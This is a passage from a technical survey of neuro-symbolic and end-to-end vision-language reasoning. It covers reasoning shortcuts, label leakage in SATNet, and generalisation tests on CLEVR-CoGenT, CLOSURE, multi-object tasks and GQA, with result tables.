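Extra rules can also help. A rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once prevents an extractor from calling a pedestrian a red light whenever the picture also contains a green light. But street scenes can contain several lights, so a strict version of this rule would exclude some real scenes. Song and Hoehndorf therefore use soft rules, which make a combination that breaks them less probable but still possible. They prove that a wrong soft rule has a limited effect, while a single wrong strict rule can make training break down. However, soft rules don't reduce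 the number of shortcuts. They influence which reading the extractor moves towards during training, but once it is fully confident in a reading that gives the right answers, they no longer affect its score.

### Shortcuts in trained systems

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of system on tasks in which shortcuts are possible. Their benchmark, rsbench, includes BDD-OIA and a computer-drawn version of it, SDD-OIA, in which they could test the ambulance rule. The table gives F1 scores for the answers and for the concepts. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

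| System | Digit sums: answers | Digit sums: concepts | Shape patterns: answers | Shape patterns: concepts | Driving: answers | Driving: concepts | Ambulance rule: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
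| Conventional network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog gives the clearest example of a shortcut. On digit sums, it got almost every answer right but misread nearly every digit and used only about half of the ten digit values. The concept bottleneck, which reports concepts and combines them with learned weights, had the best concept scores on all three tasks, but it received some concept labels. For the last two systems, the researchers had to estimate the concepts from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise.

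On the driving task, every system did worse under the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog fell from 0.80 to 0.62, even though it had the correct new rule. The best score, 0.81, came from the network with no explicit rules that uses CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions. Because the extractor had learned the wrong concepts, the neuro-symbolic design did not show its supposed advantage here, which is that people can replace the rules and keep the extractor.

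Concept labels can easily enter an experiment that is supposed to do without them, as happened with SATNet, a 2019 network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers reported that, after training on 9,000 puzzles, it solved 63.2% of test Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the digits, without being told the rules or, apparently, the labels of the given digits. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first presented in 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues traced this success to leaked labels.

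The training objective compared all 81 cells of the output with the finished puzzle, including the cells filled in at the start, which SATNet passes through unchanged. When one of those cells showed a 7, the objective therefore compared the digit network's reading with the correct value, 7, which is the same as training the network on labelled digits. In the successful runs, the system began to solve puzzles only after the network had learned to read digits.

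Chang and colleagues repeated the SATNet experiment ten times with the original code. Eight runs failed completely, and the average test accuracy was 11.9%. When they excluded the given cells from the objective, accuracy was 0% and the network read digits no better than chance. With puzzles given as symbols instead of pictures, accuracy stayed at 97.6% after the same change, so SATNet could learn the rules of Sudoku but couldn't learn the digits at the same time.

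Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, then raised the accuracy without leaked labels from 0% to 64.8%. They first sorted the pictures into nine groups by appearance, using a method that groups handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, and then used the puzzles to work out which group was which digit. This works because handwritten digits that look alike usually have the same value. Grouping by appearance may work less well for pedestrians, because one in a dark coat and one on a bicycle look less alike, but the rule uses one name for both.

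### Where the theorems stop

The theorems establish which wrong readings would score perfectly, but not how likely training is to arrive at one. Marconato and colleagues say that the frequency of shortcuts in real applications is hard to gauge, although many published experiments have run into them. The rsbench scores can't show how common they are, because Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks in which shortcuts were possible. Xu's 94 cases in 40,000 can't show this either, because they come from digit arithmetic.

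The counting theorem applies only when each picture has one correct set of concepts and that set determines the answer. The counting tool works on every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, the only one made of real street photographs, which doesn't meet the conditions.

A count of zero is also a poor guide to how hard each concept is to learn from a limited number of examples. Suppose the answer is the larger of two digits, and the same network reads both. No shortcut exists, since two pictures of d have the answer d. But if all digits are equally common, the answer is 9 in 19% of pairs and 0 in only 1%. The network gets far more evidence about nines than about zeros, so it can stay poor at reading zeros for a long time.

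All the guarantees assume that the rules are given and correct. When a system must also learn the rules, as SATNet does, wrong concepts and wrong rules can together produce correct answers, and there can be far more possible shortcuts. Even with labels for the concepts, the system may then learn the wrong rules.

The largest gap concerns pretrained extractors. The theorems assume that the network can learn any reading and has no bias towards any of them. A model that has already learned from millions of captioned pictures is strongly biased towards labelling a pedestrian as a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work like a mixture of concept labels and many simultaneous tasks, which would make shortcuts less likely. They also cite studies in which pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. In another study they cite, by Stein and colleagues, language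 models asked to produce both the concepts and a program produced poorly grounded concepts that still led to accurate answers. No theorem yet covers models that produce both, because there are no fixed rules against which to count the wrong readings.

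## Controlled experiments: changing the images, the questions or the rules

The theorems can't predict how much accuracy a trained system will lose on unfamiliar data, so researchers measure the loss. In a controlled experiment, they change only one thing between training and test, such as the colours of the cubes or the number of digits. When a system has separate parts, they can also swap one part for a better version and see whether the loss disappears.

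### New combinations of colour and shape

CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of the CLEVR benchmark, has two versions. In version A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. Version B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can be any colour in both. Systems train on version A, and a system that recognises colour and shape separately should do equally well on version B.

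Yi and colleagues compared NS-VQA, which runs a program over a table of detected objects, with four other systems. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on A.

| System | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| IEP, a module network | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| TbD, a module network | 98.8 | 75.4 |
| FiLM, an end-to-end model | 98.3 | 78.8 |
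| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| NS-VQA, shape read from grey images | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| NS-VQA, extractor trained on all combinations | 99.8 | 99.7 |

NS-VQA had the best score on version A and the worst on version B, because its concept extractor had learned to infer shape from colour. Training doesn't penalise this, since colour alone separates cubes from cylinders in version A. In version B, the extractor labels a red cube as a cylinder, and the executor correctly computes an answer from a wrong description of the scene.

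The last two rows confirm that the extractor was at fault. When Yi and colleagues hid the colours from the part that recognises shape, accuracy on B rose to 98.4%. When they used an extractor trained on ordinary CLEVR images, in which every combination occurs, it rose to 99.7%, although the question parser had still been trained only on A. The extractor's design may have made the problem worse. For ordinary CLEVR, its detector had 48 classes, one for each combination of colour, material and shape, such as "blue rubber cube". If the detector for this experiment had the same classes, 16 had no examples in version A.

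The separate parts did make NS-VQA easy to repair. Training the extractor further on 4,000 labelled images from A and 1,000 from B brought accuracy to 99.6% on A and 99.0% on B, without any new questions or programs. The rival models were trained further on 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from B, and the best, TbD, reached 96.9% on A and 96.3% on B. But when Yi and colleagues trained the extractor further only on images from B, NS-VQA's accuracy on A fell to 64.9%. The extractor had apparently replaced one link between colour and shape with the opposite one.

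Hiding the colours works only because people know that colour is unrelated to shape in these scenes. In photographs, colour often helps to tell objects apart, such as a lemon and a lime.

Researchers can also encourage this separation inside an end-to-end model. In *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a network to keep each concept's internal representation unchanged when the others vary. They then alter concepts inside the network and require the answer to change accordingly. The model learns from answers alone, and on CLEVR-CoGenT it beat the best earlier method by 1.5%. Explicit rules are therefore not sufficient for handling new combinations of attributes, and other methods can also improve performance on them.

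### Familiar phrases in new questions

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps CLEVR's images and changes the questions. CLEVR contains phrases such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube", but its questions that compare two objects never use a "same size as" phrase. CLOSURE puts such phrases into seven contexts where CLEVR never has them, with 3,600 test questions for each.

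Two of the models, FiLM and MAC, are end-to-end. The others translate the question into a program with a parser trained on all 700,000 of CLEVR's programs. NS-VQA then runs the program as ordinary code, while the module networks run it as a chain of small trained networks. These small networks are either "tensor" modules, which pass each other a large grid of features, or Bahdanau and colleagues' "vector" modules, which pass a single short list of numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five or ten training runs. "Given" means the modules received the correct program instead of the parser's.

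| Context of the "same as" phrase | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor | Tensor, given | Vector | Vector, given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a spatial phrase inside it | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| Sits inside a spatial phrase | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| In a comparison | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
| In a comparison with a spatial phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
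| After "and" | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 32.5 | 86.3 |
| After "or" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 91.5 |
| After "or", with a spatial phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 88.6 |

On the ordinary CLEVR questions most similar to the new ones, almost every score was above 90%, and NS-VQA's were all 100%. On the new questions, NS-VQA averaged 77%, only slightly more than MAC's 74%. NS-VQA handled four of the contexts well but did worse than MAC on all three that involve "and" or "or". FiLM did no better than guessing on the "or" questions, whose answers are 1, 2 or 3 with equal frequency.

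NS-VQA's failures came from the parser, its only learned part in this experiment. For example, a question might ask how many things are either cubes of any size or cylinders the same size as the red object. The program has to find the red object, collect the things of the same size, keep only the cylinders, add all the cubes and count. The executor has a function for each step, but CLEVR's own programs never combine `same_size` with `union`, the function for "or". After Bahdanau and colleagues trained the parser on 36 correct programs from each context, the same executor scored 100% on all seven.

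What the parser learned depended heavily on chance. NS-VQA scored 69.5% in the first "or" test, with a standard deviation of 28 points between training runs on the same data.

The executor in the tensor networks also failed, since even with correct programs their accuracy fell below its usual level in six of the seven tests. Given correct programs, the vector modules almost always kept their usual accuracy, except after "and". Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the large grid caused the tensor networks' failures. Further tests supported this, since modules that still passed grids did worse even when they had other features of the vector design. However, tensor modules had generalised perfectly in an earlier, simpler experiment by members of the same group, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

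Given 36 questions with answers per context, but no programs, NS-VQA reached at least 99.5% accuracy on six tests by searching for programs that gave the right answers. It reached only 51.2% on the "and" questions, because the parser gave the right programs such low probabilities that the search never tried them. With the same examples, MAC improved to 93.0% on the "and" questions, but it remained more than 15 points below its usual accuracy in two other contexts.

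The parser was a small recurrent network trained from scratch, and language models have since replaced such parsers. CLOSURE therefore provides little evidence about current program generators, but it does show that a systematic executor doesn't make the component that writes its programs systematic.

Later systems also cover new types of problem in CLEVR-style scenes. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports 100% accuracy both on finding the object that a phrase describes and on abstract patterns, and 95% on multi-step puzzles. Human reviewers attributed all five errors on the puzzles to wrong labels in the test.

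### The same rule with more objects

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Weixin Chen, Antonio Vergari and Han Zhao kept the rule fixed and increased the number of objects in the image. They used three tasks:

- **Addition:** the image shows two rows of handwritten digits, and the answer is the sum of the two numbers.
- **XOR:** the image shows a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd.
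- **Matching colours:** the image shows coloured shapes, and the answer is "true" if all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

Training images had three objects, or three digits per row for addition. Test images had three, five or seven, so an addition test image had up to fourteen digits.

All five methods used the small open VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the simplest, the VLM gave the answer directly after seeing five examples in the prompt. In the second, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 training images labelled with their answers. In Prism, the VLM describes the image and a language model with 7 billion weights applies the rule. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls vision models. In VLC, Chen and colleagues' own method, the VLM lists the concepts and passes them to a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations that computes the rule exactly.

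| Method | Addition: 3 | 5 | 7 | XOR: 3 | 5 | 7 | Colours: 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, asked directly | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 71.7 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| VLM, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 84.7 |
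| VLC | 54.6 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 |

The fine-tuned VLM was almost perfect on XOR with three digits, but its accuracy fell to 46.6% with five, about what guessing would give (50%). Its accuracy on addition fell from 79.7% to 2.5%. It had learned to answer three-digit questions without learning a procedure that also works for five.

VLC did better with more objects, but other methods beat it in some tests. The fine-tuned VLM beat it on all three tasks at the training size, by 25 points on addition. ViperGPT was slightly ahead on matching colours with three and five objects. On seven-digit XOR, VLC scored 60.3%, only about ten points above chance.

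ViperGPT's uneven scores seem to come from its vision models, since its programs were correct. Its detector failed to separate the digits in the addition images but found the shapes without trouble.

The VLMs and Prism received the rule in words, whereas Chen and colleagues gave VLC a correct circuit for it. They also told Prism's language model to output only the final value, so it could not work through the XOR step by step. Prism's accuracy was near chance even with three digits. The comparison therefore shows that exact execution beats an immediate answer from a small language model, but not that it beats a model that can write out its reasoning.

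A circuit isn't essential, since accuracy was nearly identical when Chen and colleagues replaced the XOR circuit with a few lines of Python. Getting correct rules may be the larger obstacle. When they asked a 7-billion-weight language model to turn the descriptions into logical formulas, the formulas agreed with the true rule on 80% of possible inputs for XOR, 45% for matching colours and below 1% for addition. Stronger models have reduced this problem. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that Gemini 3 could supply missing rules for CLEVR and the photograph benchmark GQA with nearly perfect accuracy.

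### How recognition errors add up

Since the circuit makes no mistakes, VLC's loss of accuracy must come from recognition errors. If these errors were independent across objects, a system that reads each object correctly with probability p would read all n correctly with probability pⁿ.

Chen and colleagues argue that task accuracy can never be lower than concept accuracy, because an image with all its concepts right always gets the right answer. This argument works only if concept accuracy means the share of images in which every concept is right, which appears to be how the study defines it.

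VLC's concept accuracy, the share of images in which it read every digit correctly, was 97.1% on three-digit XOR, which implies about 99.0% accuracy per digit. If accuracy per digit had stayed the same on longer rows, concept accuracy would have been 95.2% with five digits and 93.4% with seven. It was 64.5% and 48.8%. The seven-digit result implies about 90% accuracy per digit, so VLC misread individual digits roughly ten times as often as it did in three-digit rows.

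Independent errors at this higher rate also explain the task accuracy. The XOR is wrong only when an odd number of digits are misread, so with seven digits and an error rate of just under 10% on each, the circuit should return the right answer for about 61% of images. The measured figure was 60.3%.

Other rules tolerate more errors. For matching colours with seven objects, VLC read every object correctly in only 62.4% of images but gave the right answer for 92.2%. Two objects of the same shape and different colours are enough to make the answer "false", so misreading the other objects often doesn't change the answer.

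The prediction failed in the opposite direction on addition. Concept accuracy was 54.5% with six digits in the image, 57.8% with ten and 52.1% with fourteen. If errors had been independent across digits, it would have fallen to about 36% with ten digits and 24% with fourteen. The errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain images.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the VLM to recognise concepts, using only three-object images with every object labelled. This improved all nine scores:

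| Task and size | All concepts right: before | After | Answer right: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 3 | 54.5 | 86.5 | 54.6 | 86.5 |
| Addition, 5 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Addition, 7 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| XOR, 3 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| XOR, 5 | 64.5 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 90.5 |
| XOR, 7 | 48.8 | 74.9 | 60.3 | 83.8 |
| Colours, 3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
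| Colours, 5 | 73.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 99.2 |
| Colours, 7 | 62.4 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 97.4 |

With this extractor, VLC had the best score in every column of the main comparison except three-digit XOR, where the fine-tuned VLM was ahead by 0.03 points. Training on recognition therefore carried over to larger images much better than training on answers. But VLC was now trained with a label for every object, while the VLM was trained only on the answers. A fairer comparison would also train the VLM to write down each object before answering.

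The conclusions also depend on the VLM. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with another small open model, InternVL3.5-8B. Fine-tuned end to end on three objects, it answered 97.7% of the seven-object colour questions correctly, against 98.0% for VLC. On XOR it still fell to chance, while VLC reached 95.4% with five digits and 87.4% with seven. Recognition was also more accurate on addition than with the earlier VLM, and VLC scored 78.7% with seven digits per row. An end-to-end model can therefore learn a rule that extends to more objects, but this one did so only on the colour questions and not on XOR.

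In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the number of objects at three but changed their appearance. On the colour-matching task, the fine-tuned VLM's score fell from 100.0% to 79.8% with new colours and to 72.9% with new shapes. VLC with the fine-tuned extractor scored 98.1% with new colours and 80.6% with new shapes. The rule applies to any shape, but the extractor still has to tell the new shapes apart.

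The experiments also used SDD-OIA, the computer-drawn driving task from the rsbench suite, which has 21 concepts per image. After fine-tuning, the VLM got all 21 right in 37.3% of the test images. If errors are independent, that corresponds to about 95% accuracy on each concept, so exact rules that depend on many concepts need very high accuracy on each one. VLC still had the highest task accuracy of the methods compared.

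### Similar tests on stronger models

Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, ran a similar test that included GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first task, the model must decide whether the number of pressed switches scattered across an image is odd or even, which is the same rule as XOR. In the second task, arrows give the order of the switches. Unpressed switches add 1 to a running value at first, and each pressed switch reverses whether later ones add or subtract. The value returns to 0 after 2, so larger images don't require larger numbers.

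Madan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images with 2 to 10 switches. They trained it to write out where to look as well as the answer, so it had more guidance than the fine-tuned VLM in the VLC study. Its accuracy still fell sharply on images with 11 to 20 switches. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only a few examples in the prompt, also became less accurate as the images grew more complex.

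The two commercial models often missed switches or misread arrows. In other cases, they appeared to have the information they needed but lost track of the running value. An exact inference layer would correct the second kind of error but not the first.

Madan and colleagues also built a small network that generalised well to 20 switches without any symbolic rules. It processes one small patch at a time, with a blurred view of the surroundings, then updates its memory and selects the next location. The same kind of network was less accurate on larger images when it received the whole image at once. Processing one place at a time can therefore provide some of the benefit that advocates of neuro-symbolic systems expect from explicit rules. However, the network needed extensive guidance. It trained on recorded paths from a program that had access to the switches' locations, and on labels for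 the state of each switch it visited.

Models now differ greatly in how many objects they can count. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured the largest number of objects that each model counts exactly at least 80% of the time. This was 3 for Grok 4.20 and 7 for GPT-5 mini, but the two strongest Gemini models were still at or near 80% with 60 objects. Recognising seven objects in a simple image may no longer be hard for the best models.

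Recognition can fail when an image's appearance changes but its content doesn't. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) compared grids drawn with text characters and grids drawn with filled squares. Claude, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 all scored 34 to 54 F1 points lower on the squares. A concept extractor built from one of these models could therefore extract facts accurately from one drawing but poorly from another with the same content.

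*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives a more extreme case, although it doesn't test one rule at increasing sizes. Its 85 problems require looking carefully, for example by scanning an image for scattered details. People solved 96.1% of them, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Poor perception can evidently hold back models that reason well, and on such problems an exact inference layer would start from wrong facts.

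### New symbols, new rules and longer deductions

VLC's inference layer was correct from the start, but Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, studied systems that have to learn part of the inference. They tested the assumption that a system that can read symbols can automatically reason with them in new situations.

The iterative Logic Tensor Network solves number puzzles from small greyscale images. A standard Logic Tensor Network measures in one pass how well the rules hold. The iterative version starts with a probability for each digit in each cell, adjusts these probabilities to satisfy the rules better, moves them towards definite digits and repeats. A small network determines when the process stops. Training compares the result of every step with the finished puzzle.

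The baseline is a Logic Tensor Network trained to go from the image to the finished puzzle in one step. Both systems read about 95% of the digits in their training puzzles correctly. Shahid and Rothe then tested three kinds of change:

| What changes | Training | Test | Iterative system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Clues from 0 to 4 | Clues from 5 to 9 | 31 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Rules | Sudoku | KenKen, which adds arithmetic | 52% | 22% |
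| Length of deduction | Easier puzzles | Hard puzzles | 36% | 4% |

They conclude that reading symbols is necessary but not sufficient, and that reasoning needs its own training objective.

The test used only 50 puzzles, but the choice of puzzles can't explain differences this large. A score of 31 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 48% to 74%, and a score of 4 with about 3% to 19%. Variation between training runs is a more serious concern, because the results don't show how large it is. In CLOSURE, retraining the same system on the same data could change its score by tens of points.

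The iterative system's reported average of 51.2% also doesn't quite match its three scores of 62%, 52% and 36%, which average 50.0%. The baseline's reported average of 11.3% does match its three scores. The 1.2-point discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

In the test with new symbols, both systems identified almost none of the unseen digits correctly, yet the iterative system "solved" 31 puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that it placed different unseen digits in separate regions of its internal space, so it could distinguish a 7 from an 8 without identifying either. "Solved" must therefore mean that the grid obeyed the rules, even if its digits were wrong. This is possible with a concept accuracy near zero because renaming the digits keeps a Sudoku valid, but such a grid would be no use to someone who wanted the actual solution.

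A larger problem is that the baseline doesn't isolate digit reading. It must read the digits and solve the puzzle in one step, while the iterative system takes many steps, is trained on each one, and uses more computation at test time. Any of these could explain the difference in results. On KenKen, Shahid and Rothe add the arithmetic rules to the iterative system's repeated rule check, which the baseline lacks.

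One could test whether accurate recognition is enough by connecting a digit recogniser to an ordinary puzzle solver. If the recogniser reads a Sudoku's clues correctly, the solver will find the solution, however hard the puzzle is. For KenKen, a programmer would add the arithmetic rules. VLC comes close to this design, and its accuracy depended only on recognition. The conclusion that accurate recognition isn't enough therefore applies to systems whose inference is learned or approximate.

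Another of Shahid and Rothe's results supports this narrower interpretation. They trained a version of the iterative system that received the correct symbols instead of an image. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the rules, compared with 0.76 for the full system, and solved about eight fewer puzzles on average. They suggest that learning from uncertain readings made the full system's reasoning more robust. Correct input would never make an exact solver do worse.

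Shahid and Rothe used number puzzles on grids in all three tests to keep perception simple. The tests don't show whether the method would work on noisier images or much larger problems.

### From drawn scenes to natural images

Controlled experiments are most useful when they identify the cause of a failure. Hiding colour from one part of NS-VQA restored the system's accuracy on new combinations, so the loss must have come from that part's use of colour. Photographs rarely allow such a clear conclusion, because lighting, background, object types and questions vary together.

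The same control makes it hard to predict performance on natural images, because scores on drawn scenes can be too low or too high. *Counting Circuits* (2026) found that three popular VLMs counted better in computer-generated images of realistic objects than in images of plain dots or polygons. By contrast, *Give the Model a Finger* found that every model's exact counting failed at smaller numbers in photographs than in simple images.

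The rules cause a similar difficulty. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) cites further gains on larger problems, such as longer additions and a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more disks, but notes that the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge stays valid in the new setting. The rule for summing digits holds however many there are, whereas the simplified driving rule fails when a fallen tree blocks the road.

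## Comparisons on photographs and reports from use

Photographs are much harder to turn into facts than CLEVR's rendered scenes, which have few attributes and exactly defined relations. A photograph can show almost anything, and people use different names for the same thing, such as "bird" and "parrot". Relations such as "wearing" cannot be defined by coordinates. Objects also hide one another, so a system may have to recognise a chair from its back alone.

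Some questions need knowledge that isn't in the picture. In an example from Surís and colleagues, the picture shows a toy bear and the question is what the real animal does in winter. The best end-to-end model available to them answered "ski". ViperGPT first identified the toy as a bear, then queried a language model about what bears do in winter.

### GQA

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) is the usual test for these systems on photographs. It uses 113,000 photographs for which people had already written scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. A generator filled in 524 question patterns from these graphs and attached a program to each question. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program selects tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and looks up its colour.

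The generator produced 22 million questions. Hudson and Manning kept 1.7 million with more evenly distributed answers, because otherwise a model can score well by guessing that tomatoes are red without looking at the photograph. A model that received only the question still got 42.1% right. Strong models of the time got 54.1%, and people got 89.3%.

GQA leaves out some of the difficulty of real photographs. Its question generator avoids asking what is on a table, since several answers could be right, and doesn't offer pink as a wrong alternative to orange. The questions also have a regular structure, which suits a program. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* describes a set of 60 rules that always gives the right answer to a GQA question if the scene graph and the program are correct. The equivalent set for CLEVR has 72. The reasoning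 in GQA is therefore not very hard, and a system with these rules can fail only by misreading the picture or the question.

### A direct comparison from 2022

Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2022) made the most direct comparison of the two approaches on photographs, in *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems*. They used four end-to-end models dating from 2019 to 2021 (VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and VinVL) and fine-tuned each on the benchmark being tested. Their neuro-symbolic systems followed the design of NS-VQA, but a scene graph replaced the table of objects, and a fine-tuned language model (T5, BART or GPT-2) parsed the questions.

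Besides GQA, the comparisons used VQA, whose questions people wrote freely, and COVR, whose questions each concern several photographs. The table shows selected results as percentages of correct answers. "Before" is the accuracy without the change. For new question types and combinations, that is the accuracy when training included them, and for the transfer to VQA, it is the accuracy on GQA.

| What changes | End-to-end: before | After | Neuro-symbolic: before | After |
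|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombined photographs, counting | 55.8 | 44.6 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Recombined photographs, yes or no | 72.1 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| Another object in a GQA question | 89.1 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| "At least" becomes "no less than", counting | 53.3 | 54.0 | 48.9 | 23.7 |
| "At least" becomes "less than", yes or no | 87.6 | 21.1 | 75.1 | 52.3 |
| New question type: choose between two objects | 62.6 | 1.6 | 62.0 | 46.2 |
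| New question type: check an attribute | 75.4 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 24.9 |
| New question type: do all of these share an attribute? | 76.9 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 44.8 |
| New combination: counts with attributes | 62.6 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 70.9 |
| From GQA to VQA, yes or no | 90.6 | 86.4 | 78.6 | 52.0 |
| From GQA to VQA, open questions | 81.8 | 78.7 | 60.1 | 8.3 |

The end-to-end model is VinVL in the third row, LXMERT in the last two rows and VisualBERT in the other rows. The neuro-symbolic system uses BART in the two "at least" rows and T5 in the other rows.

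**Recombined photographs.** To test questions such as how many images in a set contain two bottles, Zhu and colleagues asked the question once per photograph, each time replacing all the others with unrelated ones, and added up the answers. The total should match the answer for the original set. VisualBERT lost 11 points on counting and 20 on yes-or-no questions, where it now answered "no" 93% of the time. It had apparently learned that the answer is usually "no" for sets with many irrelevant pictures. The neuro-symbolic system lost almost nothing, as expected, because its program checks each photograph separately.

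Despite this stability, the system answered only 49.0% of the original counting questions correctly. When Zhu and colleagues gave it the true scene graphs, it answered 99.9% correctly, so almost all of its errors came from misreading the photographs.

Contrast sets change a few words of a question and keep the picture the same. When the change replaced one object with another in GQA questions, VinVL lost nearly 16 points and the neuro-symbolic system lost 0.2. But VinVL had started so far ahead that the two scored within a point of each other on the changed questions.

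When "at least" was changed to "less than", the right answer flipped, but the end-to-end models kept their old answer 96.3% of the time. The neuro-symbolic system did better, but only about as well as guessing. When "at least" was changed to the synonymous "no less than", it did much worse than VisualBERT on counting questions because its parser often produced the wrong program for the unfamiliar phrase. Adding up to five examples of a new phrase to the training data quickly improved the parser but helped VisualBERT much less.

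**New types and combinations of question.** The neuro-symbolic system won on five of the six splits, two of them by about two points or less. This result depended on a change Zhu and colleagues made to its program language. With the original language, the system scored zero on all three new question types. A question such as "Is the child sitting on a branch or a swing?" originally needed an operation called `choose_name`, which never occurred in the training programs, so the parser could not produce it. Zhu and colleagues split it into "choose" and "name", which the parser had seen separately, and made similar changes elsewhere, reducing the number of operations from 33 to 17.

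The end-to-end model outperformed the parser-based model when the new questions were worded much like familiar ones. After training on questions about whether two particular dogs are the same colour, it could answer whether all the cats on a floor are. Those two questions have quite different programs, so the similar wording helped the parser less.

The end-to-end model clearly transferred better between benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues examined 40 VQA questions and found that the parser trained on GQA had written a correct program for more than 75% of them. Fewer than 10% of the questions needed a new operation. However, around 80% of programs failed because an object they mentioned was missing from the scene graph, compared with about 5% on GQA. For example, a program might look for a "mattress" when the scene graph labelled the same object a "bed". They could not test the neuro-symbolic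 system's transfer from VQA to GQA, because VQA has no scene graphs or programs to train it on.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. End-to-end models have grown far larger and no longer need fine-tuning for each benchmark, and neuro-symbolic systems have changed too. The GQA system in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules*, for example, searches the photograph only for what the question mentions, using pretrained models that accept free text, so it can look for a mattress directly.

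### Programs written by language models

Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on a subset of GQA and on NLVRv2, where the task is to judge whether a statement about two photographs is true. Surís and colleagues tested ViperGPT on GQA; OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge; and RefCOCO, where the task is to find the object that a phrase describes.

| Test | Program-based system | Best model not trained for the test | Best model trained for it |
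|---|---|---|---|
| GQA subset | VisProg, 50.5 | 47.8 | – |
| GQA | ViperGPT, 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| NLVRv2 | VisProg, 62.4 | – | 76.3 |
| OK-VQA | ViperGPT, 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |
| RefCOCO | ViperGPT, 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |

Both systems beat the untrained models of their time, but by less than four points on the question-answering tests, and they remained well behind the best trained models. VisProg's 50.5% came from a vote among five runs, while a single run with randomly chosen examples in the prompt scored 48.2%.

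On GQA, each program-based system was compared with an untrained model that it also uses as a component. VisProg calls ViLT (47.8%) for simple questions, and ViperGPT calls BLIP-2 (44.7%). Each system also has an object detector and a large language model that its rival lacks. Either could account for a three-point gain, so the comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the program. Most comparisons on photographs have this weakness, because the systems with explicit steps also have better or additional components.

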